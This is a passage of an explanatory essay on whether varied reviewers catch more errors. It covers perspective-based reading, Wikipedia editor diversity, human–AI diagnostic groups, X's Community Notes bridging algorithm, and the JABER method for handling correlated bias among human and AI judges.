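The experiment is consistent with the idea that people with different viewpoints find different defects, but doesn't establish it. Each developer received a detailed procedure along with a viewpoint, and any detailed procedure might work better than the usual method. To measure the effect of variety, researchers would have to compare a team of three people who all read as testers with a team in which one reads as a tester, one as a designer and one as a user.

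In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) assigned the three viewpoints to 30 students and found no significant difference in which defects the viewpoints uncovered. Students may be less able than professionals to read as a designer would, and 30 people is a small sample for detecting such differences. But the result is a reason for the council to check that its "statistics reader" and its "plain sense reader" catch different errors.

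Wikipedia provides some evidence that political variety helps. *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi et al., 2019) found that articles edited by a balanced mix of liberals and conservatives were of higher quality than articles with like-minded editors. The relationship was clearest for political articles but also held for articles on social issues and science. The study estimated editors' leanings from how much they had contributed to liberal and conservative articles, and surveys of editors suggested that these estimates were related to their actual politics.

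This is the closest evidence for pairing the councillor with the youth worker who opposes curfews. However, Shi and colleagues measured the overall quality of articles, not their number of errors, and quality also depends on coverage and sources. The editors also weren't assigned at random, so articles that attract people from both sides may differ from others in ways that also improve them, such as having a subject with more good sources.

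On Wikipedia's discussion pages, politically mixed groups had longer debates, kept more closely to the substance, and appealed more often to the site's policies. This fits Longino's condition that critics and the people they criticise need some shared standards. Without rules on what counts as a good source, the councillor and the youth worker might argue just as long and settle nothing. Long debates also take time, which is harder for the policy officer, who has to finish by five o'clock, than for Wikipedia's editors, who have no deadline.

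Another way to add variety is to combine people with models. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller and colleagues pooled 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors with the answers of five language models. Groups that mixed doctors and models were more accurate than single doctors, single models, groups of only doctors and groups of only models.

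Mixed groups of doctors and models did better than groups of only doctors or only models, so group size alone can't explain the improvement. When the models failed, doctors often knew the right diagnosis. But the doctors and models answered separately, and a formula combined their answers, so the gain may be smaller when a doctor reads the model's diagnosis first.

*Wisdom from Diversity* similarly found that averaging several models' judgements of news headlines could make bias worse, because the models were biased in the same direction. Mixed crowds of people and models were more accurate and less biased. So if a council already has three models as reviewers, replacing one with a competent person may help more than adding a fourth model.

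### Requiring opponents to agree

X's Community Notes is the largest test of a rule that requires varied reviewers. Volunteers write notes, and others rate them as helpful or not. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. X infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, rather than asking about their politics.

Wojcik and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Birdwatch*, named after an earlier version of the feature. An algorithm predicts each rating as

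rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n,

where a rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The overall average is μ, and i_u is how generous rater u is. The last term, f_u × f_n, is the part that a shared viewpoint explains. It is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. What remains is i_n, the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. In the published version, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40.

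Suppose that μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for every rater and that 90 of a note's 100 raters are on one side. They are at +1 on the viewpoint scale, and the other ten are at −1:

| | Average rating from the 90 | Average rating from the 10 | Overall average | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note both sides like | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Note one side loves | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.3 |

A simple average would favour the second note. The algorithm explains its ratings as 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 from one side and 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 from the other, which leaves an i_n of only 0.3, so X does not show it. Another 900 enthusiastic ratings from the first side would not change that. (The real algorithm also shrinks all these numbers towards zero, which the example leaves out.)

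The notes that pass seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Allen and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of 205 such notes and judged 97.5 per cent entirely accurate. They did not compare these with the notes that X had rejected, so the agreement rule may account for only part of the accuracy. People who choose to write notes about vaccines may usually get them right anyway.

The rule also blocks many notes. *Supernotes* (De and colleagues, 2025) reports that for 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note, no note won enough support to appear. Many of those notes may have been poor or unnecessary. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which someone had written an accurate note. X did not show the note to all users on 209 of those posts (74 per cent).

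A correct note can fail because one side does not want to believe it, or because too few people from that side rate it. Either way, the misleading post stays up without a correction. The council would face the same problem if the councillor and the youth worker both had to agree before anyone could change a figure. They would correct "20 percentage points" once they had both seen the study, but they might never agree on whether arrests are a good measure of crime.

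Since July 2025 X has also let AI systems propose notes, in a pilot where people still rate them. *Supernotes* tested a related method, in which a model combined several existing notes into many candidate texts and a program trained on past ratings chose the one most likely to appeal to people with different viewpoints. Across 100 posts, participants preferred the AI-written version to the best existing note 75 per cent of the time.

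This could break stalemates caused by tone, since a neutrally worded note may win over people whom a sarcastic one annoys. But the participants rated the notes' helpfulness, not their truth. Selecting text for approval from both sides has the same weakness as training on human approval. It tends to remove claims that either side would dispute, even true ones, and it keeps errors that both sides believe.

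### When another opinion adds no information

Community Notes can discount one-sided agreement because it has a long record of how each person rates. An office checking an answer usually has to decide, as opinions come in, whether to ask anyone else. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, propose a method for making that decision when the judges, human or model, may share a bias.

The method starts with a label that has two possible values, such as "true" or "false" for a factual claim. At each step it can take one of five actions:

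- accept the label;
- inspect it, by asking another judge whether the label is right;
- relabel, by getting a new label, which replaces the old one if they differ;
- arbitrate, by paying for a final decision from a more reliable source;
- leave the question unresolved.

JABER considers two explanations when judges approve a label. Either the label is right, or it is wrong and the judges share a bias in its favour. If the judges were assumed to be independent, each approval would instead increase confidence in the label. JABER estimates the probability that an inspection supports the label as σ(w + d) if the label is right and σ(−w + d) if it is wrong, where w is how well the judge can tell right labels from wrong ones, d is how strongly an active bias pushes towards approval (zero if there is no bias), and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

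If the bias is twice as strong as the judge's ability (d = 2w), the judge approves a wrong label with probability σ(−w + 2w) = σ(w) when the bias is active. The judge approves a right label with the same probability when no bias is active, so the office can't tell these two cases apart, no matter how many inspections it pays for.

For example, suppose that a label is 70 per cent likely to be right, that there is a 30 per cent chance of a shared bias in its favour, and that σ(w) is 80 per cent. Ten judges inspect the label, and eight approve it. If the office assumes independence, each approval multiplies the odds by four and each rejection divides them by four. The odds rise from 2.3 to 1 to about 9,600 to 1, so the office is 99.99 per cent sure. With the possible bias taken into account, the probability is only about 85 per cent. If judges keep approving at the same rate, it settles at

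(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 84 per cent.

Only a judgement that the bias affects differently can help at that point. If the bias comes from reading a persuasive draft, the council could ask someone who has not seen the draft to work out the figure from the study. JABER plans several steps ahead and compares the likely benefit of such a step with the resources it requires, so it may still accept a doubtful label if checking it would take too much.

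Yang and colleagues show that separate estimates of whether the label is right and whether a bias is active are not enough to choose the best action. The office also has to track how likely each combination is. Suppose both estimates are 50 per cent. If the likely possibilities are that the label is right with no bias active or wrong with a bias active, an inspection is useless and the office should relabel. If they are that the label is wrong with no bias active or right with a bias active, an inspection easily tells them apart.

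In simulations, JABER reduced the total cost of checks and mistakes by an average of 4.65 per cent compared with a version that kept only the two separate estimates. The reduction ranged from 0.6 to 13.2 per cent across 25 settings. The simulations favoured JABER because the judges behaved as the method assumes, but some advantage remained when Yang and colleagues changed the judges' behaviour.

JABER's effect on errors depended on the penalty set for each error. In one setting with a high penalty, JABER accepted a wrong label in 4.5 per cent of cases, compared with 15.2 per cent for a version that assumed independent judges. When the penalty was lower, it accepted more wrong labels than that version (26.4 against 22.1 per cent) because further checks were not worthwhile. An office that cares mainly about accuracy would have to set a high penalty.

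Yang and colleagues also tried JABER on 40 factual claims, using only AI models as judges. They gave eight claims a wrong starting label, and the judges who inspected or relabelled claims saw a background text that might be misleading. JABER ended with no wrong labels, and the version that assumed independence ended with one. But several simpler methods also made no errors. One of these fixed the order of checks in advance and cost exactly the same as JABER, so the test gives little reason to prefer JABER to a sensible fixed order.

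One of the claims was the false statement that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The background text gave the date as 22 September, which misled both the models that inspected and relabelled the claim. JABER gave their wrong label about a 76 per cent chance of being right and sent the claim to arbitration. The arbitrating model, which had not seen the background text, looked up the evidence and restored the right label. It was a different model, but looking up the date probably mattered more.

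When Yang and colleagues applied the method to existing datasets, they found a case where more AI judges added almost nothing. In a set of deliberately misleading comparisons between two answers, later judges supported a wrong first choice 68.5 per cent of the time and a right one 68.8 per cent of the time. Each approval should therefore multiply the odds that the choice is right by only 1.004. A hundred independent approvals would raise even odds to only about 1.5 to 1.

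In another dataset, later judges supported correct labels 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so their opinions helped detect errors. But the replacement labels were wrong more often than the original ones. A reviewer who correctly senses that a figure is wrong may still replace it from memory with a less accurate one.

JABER can also be too cautious. In a test on health questions, Yang and colleagues gave the relabelling model two contradictory passages. The method left every question unresolved because it estimated from earlier examples that new labels would be right only 73 per cent of the time, which made using them too risky. The new labels were actually right 80 per cent of the time, and when they cost little, always using them would have cost less than leaving the questions open.
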